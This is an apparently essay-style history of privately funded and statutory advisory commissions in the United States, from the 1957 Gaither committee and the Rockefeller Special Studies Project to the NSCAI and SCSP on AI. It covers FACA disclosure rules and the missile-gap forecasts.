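# Privately funded commissions and their influence on technology policy, from the Gaither Report to AI

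## What is a privately funded commission, and where can private money enter?

A privately funded commission is a panel of prominent people that a foundation, company, think tank or wealthy individual sets up and funds to study a public problem and recommend what government should do. It has no legal mandate. Its members are usually former officials, scientists, executives and academics, and they usually produce a report. In the United States, such panels have worked alongside official ones since the 1950s, often on the same subjects and with some of the same people. Many have dealt with threats, from Soviet missiles to Chinese progress in artificial intelligence.

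Two of the best-known American cases were public commissions, though people often classify them as private. The Gaither committee, which warned President Eisenhower in 1957 of a growing Soviet threat, was a government panel, not a Ford Foundation study, although its first director, H. Rowan Gaither, came from the foundation. Congress created and paid for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which worked from 2018 to 2021 and was chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former executive chairman of Google's parent company. Each had a private counterpart. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund, a family foundation, paid for the Special Studies Project of 1956 to 1960, and Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) in 2021 to continue the NSCAI's work.

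### Why governments ask outsiders

Congress created 174 temporary commissions between 1989 and 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026), most of them to study a policy problem or investigate an event. Congress may turn to a commission because legislators lack the expertise or because the problem falls under several committees. A bipartisan panel can make a finding easier for both parties to accept, and well-known members give it prestige. Sometimes nobody in office wants to be responsible for the decision. Five times, Congress had a commission draw up a list of military bases to close or realign. Each list took effect unless Congress rejected all of it, so no member had to vote to close a base in their own state or district.

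Presidents have had another reason to seek outside advice. Halperin (1961), in *The Gaither Committee and the Policy Process*, observed that serving military chiefs could not admit to extensive weakness in their forces, even while asking for more money, and this limited what reached the White House. A private citizen with a security clearance could report such weakness.

Critics reply that commissions let politicians avoid blame and give influence to unelected people, and that governments mostly ignore the commissions' advice. The Congressional Research Service also warns that members may bring their own agendas and biases. This is hard to prevent, because the people who know most about missiles or machine learning systems tend to work for the organisations that build them.

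### Four kinds of body

A *statutory commission* is a temporary advisory body that Congress creates and pays for by law. The main example here is the NSCAI, which Congress set up in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019 to consider how the country should advance AI for national security. *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (Levine, 2020) reports that members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose its 15 members. The House bill as introduced (text from the legislation-tracking site Bill Sponsor) allowed the commission up to $10 million of Defense Department money. That is towards the top of the range the Congressional Research Service found for reported spending by single commissions, which ran from several hundred thousand dollars to a little over $13 million.

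A *presidential panel* is a group of private citizens whom the executive branch appoints to advise it. Halperin traced the national-security version to January 1948, when President Truman appointed a group to survey foreign intelligence. Eisenhower used such groups for a growing variety of tasks, and the public came to know some of them by their chairmen's names. The Gaither committee was officially the Security Resources Panel of the Science Advisory Committee, which belonged to the Office of Defense Mobilization in the Executive Office of the President. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, the National Security Council authorised the study on 4 April 1957 as one of several on fallout shelters and civil defence.

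*Privately funded commissions* are created without such an order. Nelson Rockefeller conceived the Special Studies Project while he was president of the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, recruited the panellists, and hired Henry Kissinger, then at Harvard, as director. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, another foundation, set up a commission on educational television in the 1960s, and private donors have supported a commission on biological threats since 2014.

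A *company-sponsored task force* is a privately funded commission whose sponsors sell the technology it studies. A think tank usually hosts it and publishes the report under its own name. A foundation may have a cause or an ambitious founder, but a company can also expect revenue from a favorable recommendation.

Some bodies don't fit neatly into any of these definitions. The U.S. Institute of Peace, which is not part of Congress, established the Iraq Study Group. Congress then gave the institute money for the group and informally arranged the choice of its chairs, and many people now think of the group as a congressional commission. People also move between categories. James Perkins, a vice president of the Carnegie Corporation, sat on the Gaither committee's steering group and chaired one of the Rockefeller panels. James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories advised the Gaither committee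 and sat on the Rockefeller panel on military security. This overlap helps explain why people confuse the Gaither and Rockefeller studies. It also makes agreement between them weaker evidence than agreement between studies that had no people in common.

### Five places where private interests enter

Private interests can enter a commission even when it has a public mandate, through the sponsor's payment, the chair's own wealth, the members' employers, the staff and studies it borrows, and the money that continues its work after the mandate ends.

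The sponsor's payment is the most visible of these. Whoever pays for the staff, studies and publicity can decide that a subject deserves a commission, pick the director and choose when to publish. The Rockefeller project released its military report well before its other reports, within months of the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and it made the front page of the *New York Times*. A sponsor can do all this without dictating any findings. Statutory commissions are less exposed, though Congress allows many of them to accept voluntary services, and someone has to pay for those.

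A chair's wealth can matter even if the chair gives the panel no money. If the chair of a commission on AI holds shares in AI companies, a recommendation that government buy more AI could affect the chair's own fortune. A rich chair can also pay for things a public budget does not cover, such as a longer campaign for the recommendations. Schmidt's chairmanship of the NSCAI raises both possibilities.

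Private money can also enter through the members' employers. Most statutory commissions pay their members only expenses, so the members live on salaries from elsewhere. The Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976) prints the full Gaither report with a roster that gives an employer for almost everyone. The steering group included men from Sprague Electric, Olin-Mathieson Chemical, Bell Telephone Laboratories and Airborne Instruments Laboratories, along with the heads of Williams College and the Brookings Institution. Employees of Boeing, Lockheed, Hughes Aircraft and Raytheon worked on the project below them. Six decades after the Gaither committee, executives of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle joined the NSCAI alongside former security officials and academics, Inside Defense reported.

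A roster of members and their employers can show only that a member had a possible interest. Robert Sprague, who became the Gaither committee's director when Gaither fell ill, came from an electronics company, and the committee recommended large increases in defence spending. Yet Halperin named him among those reluctant to endorse spending programmes of any kind, so his employer was a misleading guide to his view.

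Borrowed staff and studies are easier to overlook. A panel with only a few months to work cannot do much research of its own. The Gaither committee began to form in May 1957 and reported in November, and its leaders told Eisenhower they had decided early not to "try for invention" but to concentrate on studies that large, experienced groups had already made. Part of the staff came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a private non-profit that worked for the Pentagon. The technical adviser came from the RAND Corporation, another non-profit, whose main client was the Air Force. According to Halperin, a classified RAND report directed by Albert Wohlstetter heavily influenced the proposals on the vulnerability of American bombers, and RAND's Herman Kahn influenced the analysis of civil defence. Neither institution had shareholders, but both had clients and a settled way of framing the problem,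 which a reader who checked only who had paid for the panel would miss.

Private money can enter last when a public commission's mandate expires. It can keep the staff together and the recommendations in circulation, as happened with the SCSP after the NSCAI's mandate ran out in October 2021, following one extension. The successor inherits much of the public body's standing but not its legal duties.

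### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires

Those duties come mainly from the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, known as FACA. A House committee had found in 1970 that advisory groups were multiplying without consistent rules. Two years later a Senate committee warned that, without public scrutiny, such groups could exert influence against the public interest, as Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, recount. The text now stands in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* (2024). A committee under the Act must:

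- file a charter before it meets, stating its purpose, the official it advises, its estimated cost and how long it needs;
- have a membership "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented";
- announce its meetings, open them to the public and accept written statements from anyone interested;
- keep detailed minutes, and let the public inspect and copy its working papers as well as its reports;
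- meet only when a designated federal officer is present, who can adjourn the meeting;
- close after two years, unless the President or the agency renews it or Congress has set another term.

When a presidential committee publishes recommendations, the President has a year to tell Congress what the administration will do about them or why it will not act.

The openness rules have exceptions. An agency head can close a meeting by giving written reasons, for instance to protect classified material, and the usual freedom-of-information exemptions apply to the committee's papers. A subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee generally falls outside the Act, so members can do much of the drafting in private.

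The Act is fairly mild on private interests. Congress relied on balance and publicity to control them and did not try to exclude them. Whoever creates a committee must include "appropriate provisions" to stop the appointing authority or any special interest from influencing the advice inappropriately. That clause does not bar members with a stake in the outcome, and the current regulations tell agencies looking for members to consider the groups that a committee's recommendations would affect. In 2010 President Obama ordered agencies to stop appointing registered lobbyists, but an executive who had never registered could still serve.

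The Act applies to any committee that a statute establishes, or that the President or an agency has "established or utilized", to get advice for the executive branch. It covered 1,021 committees in fiscal 2023. Statutes required 58% of them, and presidential directives 3%. Congress exempted the Central Intelligence Agency, the Federal Reserve, and committees made up entirely of federal employees, and wrote separate rules for the National Academy of Sciences. Congress can also exempt a commission in the law that creates it. It did not exempt the NSCAI, and a federal court ruled in 2020 that the Act applied.

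### How a private panel escapes

The U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1989, in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice*, that the legal meaning of "utilize" differs from the ordinary one. In the ordinary sense, officials utilize private commissions all the time, because they read the reports and meet the people who wrote them. The case concerned a committee of the American Bar Association, the lawyers' professional body, which had confidentially rated candidates for federal judgeships at the government's request since 1952. Two advocacy groups wanted the committee to file a charter and open its meetings and records.

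Everyone agreed that the government had not established the committee, so the question was whether the government had "utilized" it. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, called this "a woolly verb". Read literally, it would require a charter, minutes and a federal supervisor whenever a President asked a civil rights organisation for its opinion or consulted the President's own party about the cabinet. Brennan looked instead to the word's probable origin, a 1962 order by President Kennedy that covered outside committees only while an agency was using them "in the same manner as a Government-formed advisory committee". The bar association's committee did not meet that description, because lawyers had formed it privately, it took no federal money, and no official managed it. Brennan still thought the question was close, and he decided it this way to avoid a constitutional dispute over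 the President's power to nominate judges.

Regulators have since turned the decision into a simpler test. Under the eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), the government utilizes a committee only if it "exercises actual management or control" of the committee's operation. The rule excludes from the Act any committee that a non-federal body creates and the executive branch does not manage or control. A foundation or company can therefore choose all of a commission's members, hold its meetings in private, withhold its minutes and brief the officials it hopes to persuade without FACA applying. The sponsor does have to keep federal officials from running the commission, but most sponsors would want to do so anyway.

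There is a good case for drawing the line there. Citizens have a right to organise and to petition their government, and giving a federal officer the power to adjourn their meetings would fit poorly with that right. But the line does not separate influential groups from the rest. The bar association's committee had a regular say in who became a federal judge for more than three decades without a charter or federal money.

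The table applies these distinctions to the main bodies. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request an agency's existing records.

| Body | Who created it | Who paid | Who chose the members | Disclosure rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaither committee, 1957 | Science Advisory Committee, on a National Security Council order | Federal government; outside institutions supplied some staff | Executive branch, with Gaither leading the panel's formation | Predates FACA; report Top Secret until 1973 |
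| Rockefeller Special Studies Project, 1956–60 | Nelson Rockefeller | Rockefeller Brothers Fund | Nelson Rockefeller | Predates FACA; the project published most of its reports by choice |
| Carnegie Commission on Educational Television, 1965–67 | Carnegie Corporation of New York | Carnegie Corporation | Carnegie Corporation | Predates FACA; report published by choice |
| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, from 2014 | Private organisers, with a think tank as host | Private donors | The organisers | Outside FACA |
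| NSCAI, 2018–21 | Congress | Congress, from defence funds | Members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce | FOIA and FACA, after court rulings in 2019 and 2020 |
| SCSP, from 2021 | Eric Schmidt | Private money, with Schmidt as founding funder | Schmidt and the project's leaders | Outside FACA |

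## What did the Gaither committee say in 1957, and was it right?

In November 1957 the Gaither committee told President Eisenhower that within about two years Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most American nuclear bombers on the ground. It was wrong about the missiles, since the Soviet Union had only a handful in place as late as mid-1961. It was much closer to the truth about the bombers, which were vulnerable to attack on the ground, and some of its proposals for protecting them were good.

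### From shelters to deterrence

In the spring of 1957 the National Security Council was considering whether the federal government should build public shelters. On 4 April, six months before Sputnik, it ordered four studies of the question, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957). The council asked the Gaither committee to compare active defences, such as anti-aircraft missiles, with passive ones, mainly shelters, to see which would protect the most civilians for the money. The committee was also to assess the deterrent value of American retaliatory forces and the economic effects of a large shift in defence spending.

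That secondary request came to dominate the study. The committee, writing as the Security Resources Panel (1957), reasoned that preventing a war would protect the cities better than any defence could, and that the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's nuclear bomber force, was what prevented war. It therefore ranked protecting and enlarging SAC first and building shelters second. The logic is hard to fault, but it led a group asked about civil defence to recommend how many missiles the country should build.

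### The members and RAND

The ten members of the steering committee and a technical adviser signed the report and accepted full responsibility for it. Jerome Wiesner, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presented its findings on active defence, and William Webster of the New England Electric System presented those on shelters. After his illness, Gaither rejoined the study as a member of a separate nine-man advisory panel, which also included Robert Lovett, a former secretary of defense; John McCloy, chairman of the Chase Manhattan Bank; and Frank Stanton, president of the broadcaster CBS. Counting staff and advisers, more than ninety people took part, including Paul Nitze, who had led the drafting of NSC 68, the 1950 policy paper that argued for rearming against the Soviet Union.

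Gaither was a San Francisco lawyer and former president of the Ford Foundation. He had also helped turn RAND into an independent corporation in 1948 and chaired its trustees. The RAND connection probably mattered more to the study than the Ford one, because the committee had chosen to work from existing research and RAND had done some of the most influential. The roster printed by the Joint Committee on Defense Production understates RAND's role, since it lists only three RAND employees and omits Albert Wohlstetter and Herman Kahn despite their influence on the report.

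Wohlstetter's study was known by its number, R-290. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's collection of histories and documents on the missile gap, reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan that explains the argument. Wohlstetter asked how many American weapons would survive a Soviet first strike and still be able to hit back, whereas most public discussion compared the number of weapons on each side. His was the right question. A country could have far more bombers than its enemy and still fail to deter it if the bombers stood close together on unprotected airfields. The argument also meant that even a small Soviet missile force would be dangerous if it had enough missiles to cover SAC's bases.

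### The warning and the programme

The panel estimated that the Soviet economy was a little more than a third the size of the American one but growing 50 percent faster. It calculated that each country already spent about $57 billion a year on its armed forces and heavy industry. If Soviet military spending kept rising as it had in the 1950s and American spending stayed level, the Soviet Union might be spending twice as much as the United States within a decade. The panel also said that the Soviet Union had enough nuclear material for at least 1,500 weapons and had "probably surpassed us" in developing the intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM.

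In an appendix to the Gaither Report, the panel set out a timetable of the danger. Until 1959 or early 1960, either side could almost disarm the other by attacking its bomber bases at a calm moment. The worst period would follow, lasting until 1961 or 1962. The Soviet Union would probably have a significant ICBM force by then, while the United States would probably have neither comparable missiles nor early warning of a missile attack. Under existing plans, the US Strategic Air Command would be "almost completely vulnerable". Later in the 1960s both sides would have many missiles, and from the early 1970s the panel expected an endless race between attack and defence. It called the next two years critical and said the risk would be "unacceptable" if the government did not act at once.

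The measures to which it gave the highest value would cost $19 billion over five years. They included:

- raising the first force of ICBMs from the planned 80 to 600;
- raising the first force of intermediate-range missiles, which would have to stand on allied territory, from 60 to 240;
- building about three times the six missile submarines planned for 1965, and having the first ready at least a year sooner;
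- keeping crews on alert so that perhaps 500 bombers could take off before an attack arrived;
- spreading the bombers over more airfields, building blast-resistant shelters for many of them, and setting up radars to detect incoming missiles.

A second group of measures, to protect civilians directly, would cost another $25 billion. It consisted of better air defences, a system to shoot down missiles aimed at cities, and fallout shelters for the whole country. A fallout shelter keeps out radiation from contaminated dust but will not withstand a nearby explosion. The panel estimated that about half the population would become casualties in a medium-sized attack if nobody had shelter, and that fallout shelters would prevent nearly half of those casualties. It advised against building blast shelters on a large scale until engineers knew more about them.

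The two groups of measures would together cost about $44 billion, or nearly $9 billion a year on top of a defence budget of $38 billion. In 1961, the peak year, the addition would equal nearly a third of that budget. The panel thought the country could afford it. Defence took 8.5% of national output in 1957, compared with 14% during the Korean War. Existing taxes would just about cover the first group, but the whole programme would need higher taxes.

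All of this depended on knowing what the Soviet Union was doing, and the panel admitted that it had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities and how they were changing. It urged the government to collect more, "even if some risks have to be taken". Yet in a footnote to its list of Soviet forces, the panel called their approximate sizes "well established by the available data", while accepting that no figure could be exact. That may have been fair for jet fighters and army divisions, but it was not fair for ICBMs. The panel also left its doubts out of the timetable, which has only one Soviet schedule and no version in which the missiles come late.

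### The forecast and the record

The panel never gave a number for future Soviet ICBMs, but it must have assumed a fair number, because a few missiles could not have made SAC almost completely vulnerable. Kaplan reports that about 100 would have been enough to destroy nearly all of SAC's bases, and that official analysts thought the Soviet Union could have that many by 1959 or 1960. The table compares the panel's forecast and later official estimates with the number of launchers that analysts eventually established, using figures from Bird and Bird.

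| Forecast | What it predicted | Actual Soviet ICBM launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Gaither report, 7 November 1957 | A "significant" ICBM capability, probably by 1959 | 4 in mid-1960 |
| National estimate, 12 November 1957 | 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier in a crash programme | 38 in mid-1962; 91 in mid-1963 |
| National estimate, February 1960 | 35 on launchers by mid-1960; 140 to 200 by mid-1961 | 4 at both dates |
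| National estimate, August 1960 | By mid-1963, 200 (Army and Navy), 400 (CIA) or 700 (Air Force) | 91 in mid-1963 |
| National estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers at that time | 4 in mid-1961 |

By Kaplan's account, the figure of 500 missiles in the November 1957 estimate came from an earlier forecast of bombers. A few years before, Air Force analysts had predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have about 500 long-range bombers. They had seen 28 of a new type at an air show in 1955, assumed that at least 28 more existed, and calculated how many the Moscow factory could produce if it worked efficiently. Economists at the CIA then checked the numbers painted on the aircraft's tails and found some ending in 20 to 24 and in 30 to 34 but none in between. This suggested that the factory built bombers in batches of five, rather than the ten assumed in the forecast, and it discredited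 the "bomber gap". Kaplan writes that Air Force analysts then replaced bombers with missiles in their forecast but kept the figure of 500, because they still believed that the Soviet Union wanted a force of about that size to attack the United States.

Better information eventually settled the matter. In August 1960 a single flight of Corona, the first American photographic satellite, produced more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by the U-2 spy plane. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing and that the Soviet ICBM force hardly existed. The first Soviet ICBM worked well as a space rocket but was a poor weapon, because it needed enormous support facilities and a fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. The Soviet Union therefore built very few launch sites and waited for a better missile.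 The United States, which deployed its first ICBMs in 1959, was ahead by 1961 and probably from 1959.

The disagreement of August 1960 is especially useful for judging how much interests affected these forecasts. The Air Force, which wanted thousands of missiles, gave the highest figure. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. But even their figure was more than twice the actual number, and the figure from the CIA, which had no missiles to buy, was more than four times the actual number. Competition over budgets can explain why the services disagreed, but not why every forecast was too high.

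### Which errors were the panel's own?

In December 1957 a White House aide asked the CIA to check how many of the Gaither report's facts senators had already heard in closed testimony. Dulles (1957), in *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence (Dulles) to the Executive Secretary*, replied that, with a few exceptions, his own testimony had included every significant statement in the report about Soviet capabilities. The exceptions that are now public concerned the number of Soviet radars and some long-range predictions about missile defence. His testimony had not included the panel's comparisons of American and Soviet strength, or the timetable.

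This is good evidence that the panel inherited its picture of Soviet forces, and the panel itself credited its estimates to the intelligence agencies. Its members, who served for a few months in 1957, could hardly have known how little evidence supported the official forecasts. Most had probably never heard of the U-2, and even its photographs covered only part of the Soviet Union.

The timetable and its mistakes were the panel's own. The panel expected that the United States would probably have no significant ICBM force before 1961 or 1962, and it treated the years until then as a period when only the Soviet Union would have one. It correctly predicted that American ICBMs would probably become available during 1959, but it overestimated the delay in building sites and training crews, and it allowed for no similar delay on the Soviet side. It also made the mistake of projecting the rapid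 growth in Soviet spending and output since 1950 forward for a decade.

A third problem was how the panel interpreted evidence that didn't fit its view of the Soviet threat. It noticed that the Soviet Union had built few long-range jet bombers in recent months and apparently could not refuel its many medium-range ones in the air. It concluded that Soviet leaders were "probably taking a calculated risk" and moving their effort to long-range missiles. That was possible, but the Soviet Union might also have been in no hurry to be able to attack the United States. The intelligence analysts drew the same conclusion about missiles that autumn, so it is hard to say whether the panel borrowed it or reached it independently.

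### What it got right

The case for protecting the bombers did not depend on counting Soviet missiles. After the full council meeting on 7 November, Robert Sprague told Eisenhower and a smaller group what he had learned at SAC headquarters. He said that on a recent day when the force was not on alert, only a relatively small number of its aircraft could have taken off within the probable warning time. SAC had improved since, he added, but the weakness still needed urgent correction. This information came from the people who ran the American forces, and the panel could check it more readily than a forecast about Soviet factories.

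The remedies were sensible too. Keeping some crews ready to take off, spreading aircraft over more airfields and building radars all made a surprise attack less tempting, whether by bombers in 1958 or missiles in 1963, so they were useful even if the Soviet missiles were late. In the next few years the Air Force adopted dispersal and began to keep some bombers in the air, but it refused to build the hardened bomber shelters that both R-290 and the panel had recommended. Kaplan suspects self-interest, because dispersal and airborne alert, unlike shelters, supported requests for more aircraft. The panel was also right to praise missile submarines for their mobility and security from attack. By 1963 the Navy had several at sea, and the Soviet Union had almost no means of finding them.

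The report's best advice may have been on intelligence. Belief in a missile gap lasted as long as it did because nobody could photograph enough of the Soviet Union to disprove it. Eisenhower approved the Corona satellite programme in February 1958, three months after the panel called for greater intelligence efforts, although the timing does not prove that the panel influenced his decision.

Other recommendations aged badly. The panel thought that a determined effort could give the country a "highly effective" air defence by 1963, and it wanted a missile defence for cities as early as possible. In 1976, the Joint Committee on Defense Production pointed out that later administrations had greatly reduced air defence, that a 1972 treaty had limited missile defences, and that the only American site was closing. The joint committee's staff also accused the panel of entirely neglecting arms control,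 which is unfair, because the last lines of the panel's timetable call for "a continuing attempt to arrive at a dependable agreement on the limitation of armaments". The panel thought the months after SAC went on alert might be the best time to negotiate, but it did not propose any particular agreement or consider how the Soviet Union might respond to 600 American ICBMs.

### What Eisenhower accepted and refused

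Gaither briefed Eisenhower on 4 November, three days before the formal presentation. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), Gaither said that an enemy could knock out the bomber force on the ground "today". Eisenhower thought the force was stronger than that. He said that American bases overseas already dispersed it, and that the Soviet Union, in the middle, would face attack from many directions. He expected aircraft to remain the main means of attack for another five years, with the "true critical period" coming at the end of that time. With hindsight his date was better than the panel's, since the Soviet Union still had only 38 launchers in mid-1962.

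He agreed that SAC should disperse and complained that it was doing so too slowly. He accepted that defence spending would have to rise above $38 billion. But he ranked shelters low, and doubted that the nation could survive as an organised society if half its cities and industry were gone. He also worried about how to maintain public support for years without hysteria. Americans would carry a heavy load for a couple of years, he said, but it was very hard to get them to commit to one indefinitely.

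At the council meeting three days later, the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, made another argument against the shelter programme. He said the United States would lose its European allies if Americans built shelters and the allies could not. He added that the Soviet Union had made its greatest gains between 1945 and 1950, when American military superiority was at its height, so the contest was not mainly military. Dulles did agree with the panel that the American deterrent had to be able to survive an attack. Eisenhower said that a group in the Kremlin would probably adopt the whole programme regardless of its effect on the people, but that his government could not.

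The National Security Council decided what to do about the panel's shelter proposal on 16 January 1958. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council* records the argument. The civil defence administrator, Leo Hoegh, wanted to spend $22.5 billion on shelters and said they might save 50 million people. Vice President Nixon asked whether it would make much difference if an attack killed 40 million people or 60 million, since the country would be finished either way. Budget officials calculated that the government could pay for the panel's highest-value measures over five years and still run a surplus, but that adding shelters would produce a $19 billion deficit. The council rejected the national programme the panel wanted. It accepted the concept of fallout shelter as part of civil defence policy and asked a committee to suggest cheaper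 steps, such as research and shelters in new federal buildings.

The panel's military proposals did better. The council ordered reports, most due by April, on whether to build more ICBMs and missile submarines, speed up work on the warning radars, shorten SAC's reaction time and move its aircraft to more airfields. When it ordered these reports, the Defense Department was already planning 130 ICBMs and 120 intermediate-range missiles. That was well above the 80 and 60 that the panel had taken as its starting point ten weeks earlier, though Sputnik alone might account for the increase.

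At the same meeting the CIA director, Allen Dulles, surprised everyone by reporting that the Soviet Union had not tested an ICBM since early September. Eisenhower guessed that the Soviets were having trouble with their missiles, because in his experience armies tested a weapon more often as it neared completion. One member of the council suggested that the Soviets might be content with the tests they had already made, but Eisenhower found that incredible. By the following summer the Soviets had still fired only six ICBMs.

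Historians and officials have disagreed about how much effect the report had. According to the 1976 congressional foreword, it had no immediate effect apart from a slight increase in defence spending. Snead (1998), in *The Gaither Committee, Eisenhower, and the Cold War*, argued that it led to higher spending and a larger nuclear arsenal and gave the government a blueprint for waging the Cold War. The foreword is too dismissive, given the studies that the council ordered in January. But "blueprint" seems too strong, because the President turned down the largest civilian proposal and the military proposals mostly enlarged projects that the services had already begun.

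### Leaks, a campaign and an election

As the November meeting ended, Eisenhower said it would be interesting to see how long its business stayed secret. By 27 November, The Press' *Atomic Attack Defences* (1957) had told readers in New Zealand that a top-secret American report put Soviet military spending, as a share of output, at three or more times the American level, and implied that the Soviets would have working ICBMs by 1960. Until the government declassified the text in 1973, most people knew the report only through summaries of its warnings and could not see the passage about having too few solid facts.

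The members also wanted a public campaign. On 4 November Eisenhower told them that someone should organise groups in universities and business to explain what the country needed. William Foster, the panel's co-director, answered that only the President could do it. In May 1958 Gaither and James Perkins, with a Columbia professor who sat on RAND's board, asked Wohlstetter to speak about the bombers at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York. The talk became "The Delicate Balance of Terror", an article in the January 1959 issue of *Foreign Affairs*. The article brought the secret report's central argument to the people who wrote and argued about defence policy, without a leak. By then the private panel that Nelson Rockefeller had assembled was making a similar case in public.

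By the time the article appeared, RAND knew less about Soviet missiles than it thought. After 1958 the CIA stopped giving contractors the national estimates, so RAND's analysts saw only the figures of the Air Force, their main client. As a precaution, they tested their conclusions against smaller Soviet forces of 150 or 250 missiles, which would have been a reasonable margin if the true figure had been near 500. They did not know that some agencies now expected only 50 by mid-1961, and nobody tested the argument against a force as small as four.

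Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former secretary of the Air Force who hoped to become president, had pressed harder than anyone for the report's release. In 1958 he complained to Allen Dulles that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. His informant was Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, the company that made the Atlas ICBM. An interagency committee investigated the charge and found nothing to support it, but Lanphier was not satisfied. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it, so he argued that the CIA's count of six could not be right if the Soviet Union was about to deploy hundreds of missiles. He was right that the two figures were inconsistent, but the CIA's count was correct and the forecast of hundreds was too high. The CIA's own analysts gradually accepted this over the following months.

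Eisenhower could not answer his critics properly without revealing the U-2 flights, which he kept secret even from Symington. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 partly on the missile gap and won. His administration then had to admit there was no gap, but it still obtained more money for many of the strategic weapons the Gaither committee had wanted. Congress again balked at paying for shelters on a large scale. In the spring of 1963 Kennedy was still asking his national security adviser for a history of how the mistake had happened.

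### Evidence or preconception?

*Eisenhower and the Gaither Report* (Snead, 1997) examined the members' backgrounds and the evidence they used, and found that their preconceptions had shaped the panel's conclusions as much as the evidence had. Lovett, by contrast, had told the council that the members reached their conclusions unwillingly, "against their own liking and inclination". People often believe this about their own conclusions, so his remark is weak evidence. There is better evidence that some members changed their minds or kept them open. Gaither said that the group had at first doubted the value of fallout shelters and had become less doubtful, and McCloy told the President in person that he still had reservations about them.

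McCloy also admitted that he had never been to SAC headquarters and was relying on what others told him about the bombers' vulnerability. Their information was reliable in this case, because Sprague had the figures. But McCloy's reliance on others means that the advisory panel's prominent members added less independent support than their number might suggest.

Snead's finding fits some parts of the report much better than others. The judgement about bombers rested on evidence. The picture of Soviet missiles was mistaken, but official analysts with different careers had made the same mistake, and other members working from the same estimates would probably have repeated it. Preconception is clearest in what the panel wrote about Soviet intentions. It had found "no evidence" since 1945 "to refute the conclusion" that these were expansionist. The panel was starting from the conclusion and asking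 whether anything had overturned it. Very little could have, because so few outsiders could see what the Soviet Union was doing. The panel also assumed that Soviet leaders would build whatever they could, so it treated an estimate of what their factories might produce as a forecast of what they would have.

Eisenhower had access to the same intelligence and came to a calmer view. He had preconceptions too. He distrusted what he called government by crisis, feared what permanent high spending would do to a free economy, and knew from long experience how armies develop weapons. That experience helped him guess correctly, in January 1958, why the Soviet tests had stopped.

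## What did the Rockefeller panels add with private money?

The Rockefeller panels gave the public much the same warning that the Gaither committee had given Eisenhower in secret. Their military report of January 1958 said that the United States was losing its lead over the Soviet Union and should spend about $3 billion more on defence each year. It was wrong about the lead but right about the military chain of command. Accounts of the project often overstate its influence by saying that Eisenhower adopted its main recommendations. He carried out some of them, but he was already moving in that direction before the report appeared, and he never agreed to the spending.

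### Nelson Rockefeller and the Fund

Rockefeller learned to use panels while working for Eisenhower. As a special assistant from 1954, he gathered academics at the Marine base at Quantico, Virginia, to suggest what the President might propose at the 1955 Geneva summit. According to the *Rockefeller Statement to the Senate Rules Committee* (1974), their best-known idea was "Open Skies", a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to exchange military blueprints and inspect each other's territory from the air. Henry Kissinger impressed Rockefeller at the meetings.

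Frederick Anderson, a retired Air Force general, chaired another of these government panels. In a covering letter to Rockefeller, he conceded that officials were already considering or carrying out most of what his panel recommended, but he thought the programmes lacked emphasis and coordination. Anderson later joined the private military panel, and his assessment in the letter largely fitted its report too.

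In 1974, Rockefeller told senators at a hearing on his nomination as vice president that he had resigned from the White House because the evidence "following Sputnik" showed the Soviet Union moving quickly on missiles, and the American response seemed too small. He actually left at the end of 1955, almost two years before Sputnik. He may well have worried about missiles in 1955, but citing Sputnik gave him a stronger reason for resigning than he could have had at the time.

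Back in New York, Nelson Rockefeller asked Kissinger to take leave from Harvard and direct the Special Studies Project. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund paid for it. Rockefeller and his siblings gave to the fund every year, and their father had given it $58 million in 1951. In its *1956 Report* (1956), the fund expected the project to finish in the autumn of 1957. Kissinger agreed to six months but stayed for three years.

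According to its annual accounts, the Fund spent $98,560 on the project in 1956, $339,651 in 1957, $220,425 in 1958, $33,430 in 1959 and $64,171 in 1960, about $756,000 in total. In 1957 the project cost more than the Fund's entire administration. Rockefeller later remembered a total of about $1 million. He may have been rounding up, or counting later years, since the Fund kept the project open into the 1960s. At today's prices, $756,000 is between $8 million and $9 million, not far below the $10 million in the House bill for the NSCAI.

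Rockefeller chaired the panels and was also president of the Fund that sponsored them, as well as one of its trustees and donors. When he gave up both posts in May 1958, his brother Laurance took them over. This was normal for the Fund, whose stated policy was that trustees often took an active part in forming and running its special programmes. As a result, nobody outside the family had the authority to delay a report or ask for a different chairman.

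Nelson Rockefeller gave up the project to run for governor of New York. He announced his candidacy on 30 June 1958, after spending the early part of the year meeting Republican committees in all 62 of the state's counties, so the military report came out while he was looking for support. The study covered far more than a candidate for governor needed, so it would be unfair to conclude that he designed it in 1956 as a campaign platform. By 1958, though, a reputation for serious thought about national problems was useful to him, and the Fund was paying for the study that helped him build one.

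### Who sat on the panels

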